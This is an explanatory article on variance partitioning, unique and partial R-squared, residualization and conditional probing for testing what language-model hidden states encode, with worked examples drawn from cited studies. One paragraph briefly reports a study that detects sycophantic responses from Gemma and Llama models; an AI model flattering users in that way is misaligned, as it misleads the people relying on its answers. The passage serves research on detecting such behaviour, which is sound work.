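# Variance Partitioning and Unique R-Squared in Probing Studies of Language Models

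## Why is a high probe score not enough to show what a model represents?

Variance partitioning is a statistical method for dividing the success of a prediction among its predictors. With two sets of predictors, it separates what only one set explains from what both explain. Researchers use it to check evidence from probes of language models. A probe is a simple model, usually a linear regression or a linear classifier, that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. An accurate prediction is not enough to show that the language model represents the property, because word counts, or even the length of the text, often predict the same property nearly as well.

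### Hidden states, probes and targets

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model used in many probing studies, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. In models of this kind, a hidden state can draw on all the text up to its token, so the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) therefore probes the hidden state at the last token, which is usually a punctuation mark.

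The target, T, is the quantity to predict. A researcher runs a collection of texts through the language model, stores the hidden states, and fits a regression that finds one weight for each number in the hidden state vector, so that the weighted sum comes close to T. If the target is a category, logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability. The language model does not change. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the score depends on the choice of probe and its training data as well as on the language model.

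Suppose readers have rated several thousand sentences for how positive they are, on a scale from 1 to 9, and T is each sentence's average rating. A linear probe predicts T from the hidden state of the last token. Two much cruder cues also predict T: the number of words in the sentence, and the number of those words that appear on a list of positive words such as "good" and "delightful". Length helps if, for example, negative sentences in the collection tend to be longer than positive ones.

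### R-squared

The usual score for a numerical target is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of T)

Say the ratings have a variance of 4.0. Guessing the average rating for every sentence would then give a mean squared error of 4.0. If the probe's mean squared error is 2.0, its R-squared is 1 − 2.0/4.0 = 0.50. The probe has half the error of guessing the average, and in this sense it explains half of the variance.

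A regression with 4,096 weights and fewer sentences than that can typically fit every rating exactly, reach an R-squared of 1, and still fail on the next sentence. Researchers therefore compute the score on data that played no part in the fitting:

held-out R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe on new sentences / squared error of guessing the average on new sentences)

Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, define held-out R-squared as a comparison between the fitted model and a null model that always predicts the average of the training data. Ordinary R-squared lies between 0 and 1, but the held-out version has no lower limit, and a negative value means that guessing the average would have worked better. Hawinkel and colleagues also multiply the variance by (n + 1)/n, where n is the number of observations, because the average is an estimate. With 4,000 sentences,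 this changes a variance of 4.0 to 4.001. When data are scarce, the researcher can use cross-validation to test the probe on new sentences. This means splitting the collection into parts, fitting the probe on all parts but one, testing it on the remaining part, and repeating until every part has served as the test.

### What a score of 0.50 leaves open

Now suppose that a regression on the two cues alone, without a language model, reaches a held-out R-squared of 0.40. Two very different language models could produce the probe's 0.50. One might do little more than count words, so that its last hidden state contains the number of words, the number of positive words and how strongly positive they are. A probe on that state would predict as positive a rating for "not good" as for "good". In the other model, the layers combine the words, and the negation lowers the predicted rating. If few sentences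 in the collection contain a negation, both probes can score 0.50.

Subtracting the cues' R-squared of 0.40 from the hidden states' 0.50 gives only the minimum that the hidden states add. Sampling noise aside, the best regression on both does no worse than 0.50, so the hidden states add at least 0.10 to the cues. They could add 0.50 if what they encode about the target is unrelated to length or positive words. Even the 0.10 may come only from the strength of individual words, which a plain count ignores. Unique R-squared is the gain from adding the hidden states to a regression that already has the cues.

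The tallying model is plausible. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) took a model's representations of single words, presented without a surrounding sentence, and projected them onto an axis for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is). The projections were compared with human ratings from a lexicon of 44,728 English words, and the correlation reached 0.71, an R-squared of about 0.50.

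Any information about the target that a language model's hidden states contain "beyond the cues" must still come from the text, because the model computes those states from the text. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The layers can, however, put the information into a form that a simple probe can use. Comparing the hidden states with simpler predictors is informative because those predictors start from the same text but process it less.

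### The baselines in use

A baseline, B, is a simpler set of predictors that researchers compare with the hidden states. Researchers use the following kinds of baseline, each of which tests something different.

| Baseline | What the predictor receives | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | Nothing about the text | Whether the probe improves on a constant guess |
| Surface features | Text length, word length, punctuation | Whether the outward form of the text gives the target away |
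| Word counts | How often each word or short character sequence occurs | Whether the choice of words is enough |
| Static word vectors | One fixed vector per word, the same in every sentence | Whether word meanings out of context are enough |
| Another model's text embedding | A vector for the whole text from a separate encoder | Whether the information is particular to the model under study |
| The model's own input layer | Token vectors before the first layer has processed them | Whether the layers add anything to the identity of the tokens |
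| An untrained network | Hidden states from the same architecture with random weights | Whether training made the difference |
| The model's output probabilities | The probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens or answers | Whether the hidden states hold more than the output already reveals |

Studies often combine several baselines. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes with baselines built from character sequences, words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics, and the average input embedding. A baseline can also use just a few surface features. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), which predicts language learners' proficiency from their essays, uses essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

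Word counts are the most common text-only baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), whose classifiers separate safe from unsafe prompts, describes how to build one with TF-IDF weighting. Each prompt becomes a list of numbers, one per vocabulary word. A word's number is higher if the word occurs often in that prompt and lower if it occurs in most prompts. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each word, just as a probe learns a weight for each number in a hidden state.

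How well word counts alone can predict a label depends heavily on the label. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained word-count classifiers to detect sycophantic responses and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). For responses by Gemma-3-12B, the word-count classifiers reached 0.91 on opinions and 0.97 on factual questions, and probes on the hidden states did only 0.01 to 0.03 better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes did 0.03 to 0.08 better. The paper attributes the difference to structure "not recoverable from text alone". That claim is too strong, because the hidden states are computed from the text, and a better text classifier might recover what the weighted word counts missed.

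For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a score of 0.83 for word counts and 0.97 for a probe transferred without new labels. The paper attributes the difference to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. A baseline can also look weak because it was trained on too little data. In the same paper, a word-count classifier for toxicity scored 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000.

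*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the most frequent answer and a classifier given the prompt text. This is a sensible minimum, but it rules out only the cues that the text classifier can use. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) uses the term "floor" for the score achievable with such restricted inputs.

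Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes on four language models to predict three labels for a user's query: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything in the world. The probes got all three labels right for 92.5 to 94.8 percent of 920 test queries. A classifier using only single words and word pairs reached 83.3 percent, and adding character sequences raised this to 86.0 percent. Embeddings from E5, a separate text encoder and a less crude baseline, reached 84.1 percent. Most of the probes' accuracy could therefore be reached without the models under study.

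Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 queries whose wording points to the wrong answer. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory, but supplies the number it asks for. The baselines' scores fell to between 36 and 39 percent, and the probes' scores fell to between 58 and 62 percent. The wider gap supports the claim that the hidden states hold more information than the baselines could use. The drop in the probes' scores suggests that they had also relied on wording.

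Comparing a probe on a later layer with one on the model's input embeddings shows how much the layers contribute to accuracy. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports this comparison for a task with ten emotion labels. The best probe, on layer 11, reached 63.6 percent accuracy. A probe on the input embeddings reached 54.5 percent, almost the same as word counts (54.6 percent), so the layers from the embeddings up to layer 11 account for about nine points.

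Probes can do surprisingly well on networks with random weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found that a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6 percent accuracy from the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, and with 96.3 percent from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that when a model kept its trained input embeddings but had the layers above them randomized, a probe on the last layer could still predict the coordinates of places with an R-squared of about 0.38.

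Output probabilities matter most when the target is something the model also expresses, such as its confidence in an answer. If the probability of the answer predicts correctness as well as a probe does, the probe reveals nothing that the output doesn't already show. In a related comparison, Choo and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B to classify the queries in writing. Its answers were fully right for 68.0 percent of queries, compared with 94.0 percent for the probe, but the probe had 1,600 labelled examples and the prompt had only four.

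### Three designs

In the examples so far, the hidden states predict a label. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses this and predicts the hidden states from features such as grammatical category, static word vectors and speaker identity, because probe scores for different properties are not on a common scale. A conventional probe on the speech model wav2vec2 recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5 percent balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, but this does not show that the speaker shapes the hidden states more than the speech sound does. When the hidden states are the target, each feature accounts for some share of the same variance.

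Other researchers use hidden states to predict a measurement from outside the model, often a brain recording. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports how well hidden states predict fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain. It also includes probes for sentence length and for the words a sentence contains.

The running example fits each design if we change the target, T. T can be the readers' rating, the hidden state, or the activity in a reader's brain. Sentence length and positive words may be correlated with all three, so each design still needs a baseline.

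### Control tasks

An older concern was that the probe might learn the task itself. With enough training data, a flexible probe can memorize which answer goes with which word, using the hidden states only to tell words apart. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so its slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

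Pimentel and colleagues objected that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task, which makes pure memorization the best strategy. Belinkov noted that control tasks are hard to extend from words to whole sentences.

Researchers still adapt the shuffled-label control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed, which is more common for early positions. One of its controls shuffles labels only among hidden states at the same position. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can still use position to predict them, so the real probe's advantage must come from something else. This control partly serves as a baseline because it holds one correlated predictor, position, fixed.

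Most control tasks don't rule out that a probe is reading a simpler feature correlated with its target. A probe that reads a positive-word count from the hidden states would do well on real ratings and fail on random ones, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nonetheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target. In *From Encoding to Generation*, shuffling the training labels lowered the emotion probe's accuracy to 10.6 percent, close to the chance level of 10 percent, but word counts with the true labels reached 54.6 percent.

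## How is unique R-squared calculated?

Dividing the explained variance between two sets of predictors takes three regressions, all with the same target and the same sentences. One regression uses the baseline, B. Another uses the candidate representation, H, which is whatever part of the language model a study is testing: the whole hidden state, a single direction in it, or a few features taken from it. The third, the joint model, uses B and H together. Three subtractions then give the parts:

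unique H = R²(B,H) − R²(B)

unique B = R²(B,H) − R²(H)

shared = R²(B) + R²(H) − R²(B,H)

Unique H is the increase in R² from adding H to the baseline, B. Shared variance is the explained variance that is not unique to either set. It can't be estimated directly from a regression, so it is calculated by subtracting unique B and unique H from R²(B,H). The result can be negative.

In the earlier example, the two cues alone score 0.40 and the hidden states alone score 0.50. If the joint model reaches 0.55, the hidden states have a unique share of 0.15, the cues have 0.05, and 0.35 is shared. If it reaches 0.80, the hidden states have a unique share of 0.40, the cues have 0.30, and only 0.10 is shared.

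The same subtraction works with other measures of prediction. In *Back to the Future*, Upadhye and Futrell (2025) measure how much the words after a given word help to predict it. They take the word's log-probability given the text on both sides and subtract its log-probability given only the text before it. In "I went to the post office to send packages through the mail", the later words strongly predict "send", but the earlier words do too, so the difference is small and a score based on the later words alone would overstate what they add.

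### A worked example

The calculation is short when each set of predictors contains only one variable. Let T be a sentence's average rating, B its number of positive words, and H its position along one direction in the hidden states, all standardized to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose T correlates 0.6 with B and 0.5 with H, and B and H correlate 0.5 with each other.

The R-squared of a single predictor is its squared correlation with the target:

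R²(B) = 0.6² = 0.36

R²(H) = 0.5² = 0.25

The joint model predicts T as b₁B + b₂H. Least squares chooses the two weights so that the remaining error correlates with neither predictor, which gives two equations:

b₁ + 0.5b₂ = 0.6

0.5b₁ + b₂ = 0.5

Subtracting half of the first equation from the second leaves 0.75b₂ = 0.2. So b₂ is 0.267, and b₁ is 0.467. The joint R-squared is the sum of each weight times its predictor's correlation with T:

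R²(B,H) = 0.467 × 0.6 + 0.267 × 0.5 = 0.280 + 0.133 = 0.413

The subtractions then give:

unique H = 0.413 − 0.36 = 0.053

unique B = 0.413 − 0.25 = 0.163

shared = 0.36 + 0.25 − 0.413 = 0.197

The parts sum to 0.053 + 0.163 + 0.197 = 0.413, as they should, leaving 0.587 of the variance unexplained. The direction alone explains a quarter of the variance in the ratings, but the positive-word count also explains nearly four fifths of that quarter.

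The two products in the joint R-squared, 0.280 and 0.133, also add up to 0.413, but each includes some of the shared variance, so neither is a unique share.

The identities also hold for held-out scores if all three regressions use the same test sentences. The unique share can be negative on held-out data, because extra predictors sometimes make the joint model's predictions worse.

### Where the method comes from

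Researchers divided explained variance in this way long before language models existed. In educational statistics, the method is called commonality analysis, and the parts are called "unique" and "common" effects. Ecologists call it variation partitioning. In *Partialling out the Spatial Component of Ecological Variation*, Borcard, Legendre and Drapeau (1992) asked whether the environment still explains which species live where after accounting for location. Nearby places tend to have similar conditions, so an apparent effect of the environment might only reflect location.

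Borcard and colleagues divided the variation in species abundance into a purely environmental part (unique H), a purely spatial part (unique B), a spatial component of the environmental influence (shared variance), and an undetermined remainder (unexplained variance). Here, the environment corresponds to H and location to B. The team applied the method to mites in a peat blanket, forest vegetation and aquatic bacteria.

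### Unique R-squared and partial R-squared

The unique R-squared of 0.053 is a share of all the variance in T. A study may instead report how much H explains of the variance that the baseline left over. This is the partial R-squared:

partial R² of H = unique H / (1 − R²(B)) = 0.053 / 0.64 = 0.083

The partial correlation is the square root of this number, with a plus or minus sign for the direction of the relationship. Here it is 0.289. Three papers could report the same result as 0.289, 0.083 and 0.053.

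The choice between the two shares can reverse a comparison. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) probed neural networks that predict the properties of molecules. The baseline was a molecule's composition, meaning the proportions of its elements and its number of atoms. After composition was removed from the representation of a network called PaiNN, a linear probe reached a held-out R-squared of 0.171 for dipole moment (how unevenly charge is spread over the molecule) and 0.051 for polarizability (how easily an electric field shifts that charge). As shares of the total variance, these values suggest that PaiNN adds more to the prediction of dipole moment. Composition alone explained 0.199 of the variance in dipole moment and 0.868 of the variance in polarizability, which leaves 0.801 and 0.132. Dividing by these remainders gives partial shares of roughly 0.21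 for dipole moment and 0.39 for polarizability.

Both measures are valid, but unique R-squared gives the probe's gain as a share of the total variance, while partial R-squared gives it as a share of the variance the baseline leaves unexplained. Unique R-squared is the better default because it can be added to the other parts of the partition. Partial R-squared can also make a trivial gain look large. If a baseline reaches an R-squared of 0.98 and a probe adds 0.01, the partial R-squared is 0.5. Readers can convert either measure into the other if a paper also reports the baseline's R-squared, R²(B).

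### Residualization

Many studies remove the baseline before fitting the probe instead of subtracting scores afterwards. Residualizing a variable means regressing it on the baseline and subtracting the prediction. In the worked example, the best prediction of H from B is 0.5B, so the residualized H is H − 0.5B, with variance 0.75. The residualized T is T − 0.6B, with variance 0.64.

A researcher can residualize H, T or both. The covariance between target and predictor is 0.2 in each case, but their variances differ. R-squared with one predictor is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, so R-squared differs too.

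| Regression | Calculation | R-squared | Share of all variance in T | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T on residualized H | 0.04 / (1 × 0.75) | 0.053 | 0.053 | Unique R-squared, squared semipartial correlation |
| Residualized T on residualized H | 0.04 / (0.64 × 0.75) | 0.083 | 0.053 | Partial R-squared, squared partial correlation |
| Residualized T on H | 0.04 / (0.64 × 1) | 0.063 | 0.040 | R-squared on the residuals |

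Residualizing only H gives the unique R-squared, and residualizing both H and T gives the partial R-squared. Residualizing only T gives neither. It attributes 0.040 of the total variance to H, when the true contribution is 0.053. The error is easy to miss because the regression's R-squared is 0.063, which is higher than the unique R-squared.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem explains the difference. It states that regressing T on the residualized H gives H the same weight as in the joint model, whether or not T is also residualized. In the example, dividing the covariance of 0.2 by the variance of 0.75 gives 0.267, which matches the weight in the joint model. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) concludes that residualizing the predictor is essential but residualizing the target is optional.

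If H keeps its original form, the weight is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2, which is too small. The original H is 0.5B plus the residual. The residualized T has no linear relationship with B, so the 0.5B inside H acts as noise. A larger weight on H would make better use of the residual but would also add more of this noise to the predictions, so least squares gives a smaller weight.

With a single predictor, the regression recovers the unique share multiplied by the fraction of H's variance that B cannot predict, which is 0.75 here. If positive words predicted 90 percent of the variance in H, the regression would recover only a tenth of the unique share. A researcher who subtracts the word-count prediction from the ratings and then probes the remainder will therefore understate H's unique share, by a larger fraction when H and the baseline overlap more.

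Researchers do not always make clear which variables they residualized. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) studied steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's hidden states to change its behavior. They measured how reliably the vectors shifted the model's answers for 38 datasets and six language models. They compared this reliability with a signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between the hidden states of desired and undesired answers relative to their spread. The two correlated at 0.74 after controlling for the dataset.

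Bhattarai and Alhanai call this a partial correlation and describe correlating their metrics "with the residuals". They may have used residuals for both variables or only for the steering result. If only for the steering result, 0.74 would understate the partial correlation. Either way, its square, 0.55, is a share of the variance that remains after accounting for differences between datasets. Converting it to a share of the total variance requires knowing how much the datasets explain on their own.

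The theorem follows from linear algebra alone, so it needs no assumptions about how the data arose. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) notes that statisticians have known it since Yule's 1907 work. Standard errors need a correction, however, because software that receives only residuals doesn't account for the baseline weights already fitted and so counts too many degrees of freedom. With 1,000 sentences, 500 baseline weights and one direction as H, the uncorrected standard error would be about 29 percent too small.

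### Residualization on held-out data

Subtraction and residualization give exactly the same unique R-squared when the regression is fit by ordinary least squares and scored on the data used for fitting. Probing studies usually score new data and often penalize large weights, so the two methods can give different values.

Steier calculated both versions for the HOMO-LUMO gap, the energy difference between two electron levels of a molecule. For a network called ViSNet, residualizing only the representation gave 0.444, and residualizing the target as well gave 0.826. Most of this increase comes from the smaller denominator. Composition explains 0.389 of the variance, so the denominator shrinks from 1 to 0.611. That change alone would raise the result to only 0.73 (0.444 / 0.611), so the rest of the increase must come from the estimation.

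The order of the networks is evidence for the same conclusion. ANI-2x scored below a pretrained network called MACE when only the representation was residualized (0.276 versus 0.295) and above it when both variables were (0.691 versus 0.644). Dividing every score by the same 0.611 cannot change their order. Steier considers the swap within the margin of error, which seems reasonable, but it means that small differences between residualized scores are not very reliable.

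The regression that removes the baseline also has to be fitted without the test data. For the main results, Steier fitted it on the training molecules of each fold and applied it unchanged to the test molecules. When the fit included the test molecules, ViSNet's score was 0.444 instead of 0.513. The average difference across networks was about 0.04, and their ranking stayed the same.

A more serious problem is that linear residualization removes only what a linear regression can predict. Steier demonstrated this with average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear probe on the residualized representations scored about zero, as it should. Gradient boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, scored between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same residuals. The trees could reconstruct the removed information from nonlinear traces of composition that remained in the representations.

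This undermines one of Steier's own interpretations. On the HOMO-LUMO gap, a small neural network trained on the residuals of ANI-2x reached an R-squared of 0.784, while the linear probe reached 0.331. Steier takes this as a sign that the residuals contain rich geometric information in a nonlinear form. But composition linearly explains 0.389 of the variance, so a prediction that used none of that part could reach at most 0.611. At least 0.17 of the 0.784 must therefore come from information about composition that the network recovered from the residuals. For a language model, the equivalent mistake would be to subtract word counts from the hidden states, train a nonlinear probe on the result, and credit its whole score to something other than word counts.

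### Does the residual still measure the same thing?

Psychologists who study language widely used residualization around 2010, often to handle strongly correlated predictors. Wurm and Fisicaro (2014) argued in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does* that many of these psychologists had misunderstood it. They reanalyzed the times ten people took to read seven sentences. The predictors, which correlated at 0.696, were the number of words and the number of new arguments (participants or things that a sentence introduces).

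With both original predictors in the regression, each extra word added 0.317 seconds, and the effect of new arguments (0.664 seconds each) was not statistically significant. When Wurm and Fisicaro residualized the number of words, its effect and standard error stayed the same, but the effect of new arguments rose to 1.512 seconds and became highly significant. A regression that leaves out the number of words gives the same effect for new arguments. Residualizing one predictor assigns all of the shared variance to the other, whose result then "controls for nothing", as Wurm and Fisicaro put it.

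Residualizing one predictor can greatly change the result for the other. In their simulations, two predictors correlated at 0.75 with each other and at about 0.32 and 0.22 with the target. The weaker predictor was significant in 6 percent of samples when neither predictor was residualized, and in 62 percent when the stronger one was. In the worked example above, a regression on B and the residualized H would give B a weight of 0.6 and attribute 0.36 of the variance to it, although its unique share is 0.163. The result for H would still be correct.

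Wurm and Fisicaro also object that residuals are hard to interpret. Number of words with new arguments removed is the set of errors left over from predicting number of words from new arguments, not a purer measure of sentence length. They cite a study of basketball players in which taller players get more rebounds only if the analysis ignores weight. Height and weight are closely related in real players, and it is unclear what "height without weight" would refer to. They also quote a paper that reports an effect of "residual meaningfulness" and, in the same sentence, calls the variable "meaningfulness".

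García, Salmerón and colleagues defend the method in *Residualization* (2019). They agree on the algebra and prove that residualization does not change the overall R-squared, the predictions, or the result for the residualized predictor. They think the changed meaning can be useful, because a researcher may want to know the effect of only the part of a variable that is unrelated to the others. In *Unraveling Residualization* (2024), García García, Salmerón Gómez and García García accept that researchers should residualize a variable only if they can interpret the result.

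The main example from García García and colleagues supports the critics more than the defense. They model interest rates with a short-term and a medium-term component that correlate at −0.992. For January 1985, residualizing the medium-term component changed the short-term coefficient from 14.35 to −6.54, which they consider more economically sensible. But they had already proved that a coefficient obtained this way equals the one from a regression without the residualized variable, so dropping the medium-term component would also have given −6.54.

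None of this affects the unique R-squared of H, on which both sides agree, but it does affect how a study may describe its result. If H is a direction that tracks sentiment, the algebra does not guarantee that the residualized H is "sentiment without word counts." Steier, for example, calls the paper's residual "geometric" for short but explains that it also includes the pattern of chemical bonds and nonlinear effects of composition.

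*Important considerations in using statistical procedures to control for nuisance variables* recommends reporting how much variance the residual shares with the original predictor, so that readers can judge whether the two still measure the same thing. In the worked example, they share 75 percent. If word counts predicted 95 percent of the variance in H, the residual would share only 5 percent with H, and we could infer little about the original direction from a finding about the residual. For questions about unique contributions, Wurm and Fisicaro recommend a single regression with the original predictors, which is the joint model. Subtracting the baseline's R-squared from the joint model's gives the unique share without a residual to interpret.

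## How does conditional probing differ from subtracting a baseline's score?

Calculating a unique share requires the joint model, but many studies never fit one and instead report the difference between a probe's score and a baseline's. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does this for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probe scored 2.4 points above the strongest prompt-based baseline across all questions, but 2.5 points below it on questions about obscure facts. The paper's conclusion that hidden states add little to the prediction of correctness does not follow from these differences, because the probe and the baseline may succeed on different questions. In that case, the two together could do much better than either one.

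Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call the older practice baselined probing and propose an alternative. With Perf for the score of a probe on held-out data, the two calculations are:

baselined probing = Perf(H) − Perf(B)

conditional probing = Perf([B; H]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here [B; H] is the baseline vector concatenated with the candidate representation. In [B; 0], zeros replace H so that both probes receive inputs of the same length. The zeros carry no information, so a probe trained on B alone would work equally well. If the score is R-squared, conditional probing gives the unique R-squared of H.

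### Why a negative difference proves little

Hewitt and colleagues motivate conditional probing with a thought experiment about parts of speech. Most English words have only one part of speech, so knowing the word is enough to determine it. A few, such as "love", have more than one. They imagine a representation that records the part of speech only for these ambiguous words.

Suppose a text has 100 words, of which 90 are unambiguous and 10 are ambiguous. A probe on word identity labels the 90 correctly and, by choosing each ambiguous word's usual tag, gets 6 of the 10 right, for a score of 96. A probe on the representation labels all 10 ambiguous words correctly but has to guess "noun" for the other 90 and gets 20 of them right, for a score of 30. Subtraction gives 30 − 96 = −66. A probe with both inputs labels all 100 words correctly, so conditional probing gives 100 − 96 = +4. Subtraction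 makes the representation look worthless, even though it supplies everything that word identity leaves undecided.

The two quantities differ by exactly the baseline's own unique share. Adding and subtracting R²(H) in the definition of unique H gives:

unique H = R²(B,H) − R²(B)

= [R²(H) − R²(B)] + [R²(B,H) − R²(H)]

= [R²(H) − R²(B)] + unique B

In the earlier example with one direction and a positive-word count, the direction had an R-squared of 0.25 and the word count had 0.36. Subtracting the word count's R-squared from the direction's gives −0.11. Adding the word count's unique share, 0.163, to this difference gives the direction's unique share, 0.053.

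With unlimited data, unique B is never negative, so the plain difference is a lower bound on H's unique share. This is why the gap of 0.10 between the hidden states and the two cues was only a minimum. Garg points out that the bound is exact when H retains everything in the baseline that helps predict the target. The same reasoning applies to accuracy and log-loss.

A clearly positive difference is therefore good evidence that the hidden states add information beyond the baseline. On the queries with misleading wording, the Llama 3.1 8B probes of Choo and colleagues beat word counts by 11.7 to 22.9 points, depending on the label, so, sampling error aside, the hidden states add at least that much to word counts. If the difference is negative, the hidden states may still add information, and only the joint model can determine whether they do.

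Sometimes the joint model confirms that the hidden states add nothing to the baseline. Garg probed Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, for whether each square is black, white or empty. The baseline recorded where players had placed discs but ignored the flips that change a disc's color. A linear probe on the hidden states reached an accuracy of 0.745, and the baseline reached 0.768. Together they reached 0.767, so the hidden states added nothing that a linear probe could use. When the target was whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, adding the hidden states to the baseline raised accuracy by 0.180.

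The bound can fail with finite data. In Garg's simulated task, where a transformer combines the results of several studies, a linear probe on the hidden states reached an R-squared of 0.60 for one target. Adding the baseline lowered it to 0.59. The plain difference therefore exceeded the conditional gain by 0.01, well within the variation between training runs.

Subtraction has a further weakness when researchers compare layers. The baseline's score is the same for every layer, so subtracting it lowers the curve of probe scores across layers without changing its shape. Conditional probing can show a different trend, because layers may differ in how much their information overlaps with the baseline's.

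### Information that a probe can use

Hidden states contain nothing that was not already in the text, so Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, can't explain what the conditional gain measures. Mutual information is how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another for an observer with unlimited computing power. Under the data-processing inequality, no computation on a text can increase the text's mutual information with a target.

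*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* applies this result to the language model BERT. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, one could in principle reconstruct a sentence from its hidden states, so the two carry exactly the same information about syntax. The paper concludes that, on this definition, looking for syntax in the hidden states is "nonsensical". A perfect probe would measure how much the rest of a sentence helps identify a word's part of speech, which is a fact about the language, not about BERT.

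Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but conclude, rightly, that mutual information is the wrong quantity for probing to estimate. A list that gives every sentence its own serial number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's hidden states do, even though serial numbers would be a poor basis for predicting parts of speech.

Their replacement comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The theory limits the observer to a stated family of prediction functions, V, such as all linear probes. Its basic quantity is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a probe gives to the true answer. Let L(X) be the lowest average log-loss that any member of V can reach when given X, and L(nothing) the lowest it can reach without an input. Then:

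V-information from X to T = L(nothing) − L(X)

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message and its plain text carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. Decryption makes the information usable to that reader without adding new facts. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that a computed feature can only make existing information more usable.

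Xu and colleagues defined the measure for a single input. Hewitt and colleagues extended it to several, which allows conditioning on a baseline:

conditional V-information from H to T, given B = L(B) − L(B,H)

The probe family has to include functions that ignore any chosen input. This guarantees that the conditional quantity is never negative in the population, because a probe can ignore H when H doesn't help. A linear probe can ignore an input by setting its weights to zero. A network whose first layer is frozen at random weights can't, because that layer mixes B and H before any trainable part can separate them.

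V-information also explains why subtraction and conditioning can give different results. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* estimates a conditional quantity by subtraction. This is valid for Shannon information because the hidden state determines the word, so word identity adds no unique information. Real probes have to recover the word from the hidden state and may fail. For part-of-speech tagging, the paper's estimated gain of BERT over fastText, a set of static word vectors, was negative in six of eleven languages, down to −0.13 bits in Turkish. The true Shannon gain cannot be negative, and the paper attributes the result to limited training data. A joint probe would have received the word vectors directly, so it would not have needed to recover them.

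The result depends on V, so a study should state its family of probes alongside the gain. For example, it should report that the hidden states add 0.2 bits for a linear probe, not just that they add 0.2 bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends the best-performing probe available, whatever its complexity, because it aims for the tightest estimate of mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about the form in which a model stores a property. Simpler families also have a statistical advantage, since Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks as the number of examples grows, with a tighter bound for simpler families.

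### From log-loss to R-squared

For a numerical target, conditional V-information and unique R-squared are the same quantity on different scales. Suppose the probe outputs a normal distribution centered on its prediction, m, with its variance fixed at ½. The log-loss for a true value t is then:

−log p(t) = (t − m)² + ½ log π

The average log-loss is therefore the mean squared error (MSE) plus a constant. The constant cancels when we subtract one log-loss from another:

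L(B) − L(B,H) = MSE(B) − MSE(B,H)

Dividing by the variance of T turns each error into 1 − R²:

[L(B) − L(B,H)] / Var(T) = [1 − R²(B)] − [1 − R²(B,H)] = R²(B,H) − R²(B)

Xu and colleagues proved the single-input version, and Garg derived the conditional one. In the running example, the ratings have a variance of 4.0. The cues give an R-squared of 0.40 and one of the joint models gives 0.55, so their mean squared errors are 2.4 and 1.8. Dividing the difference of 0.6 by the variance gives 0.15, the unique share from before.

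The 0.6 is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). On its own it means little because it depends on the rating scale. Doubling every rating would quadruple it. R-squared doesn't change with the scale, so it is better to report for a numerical target.

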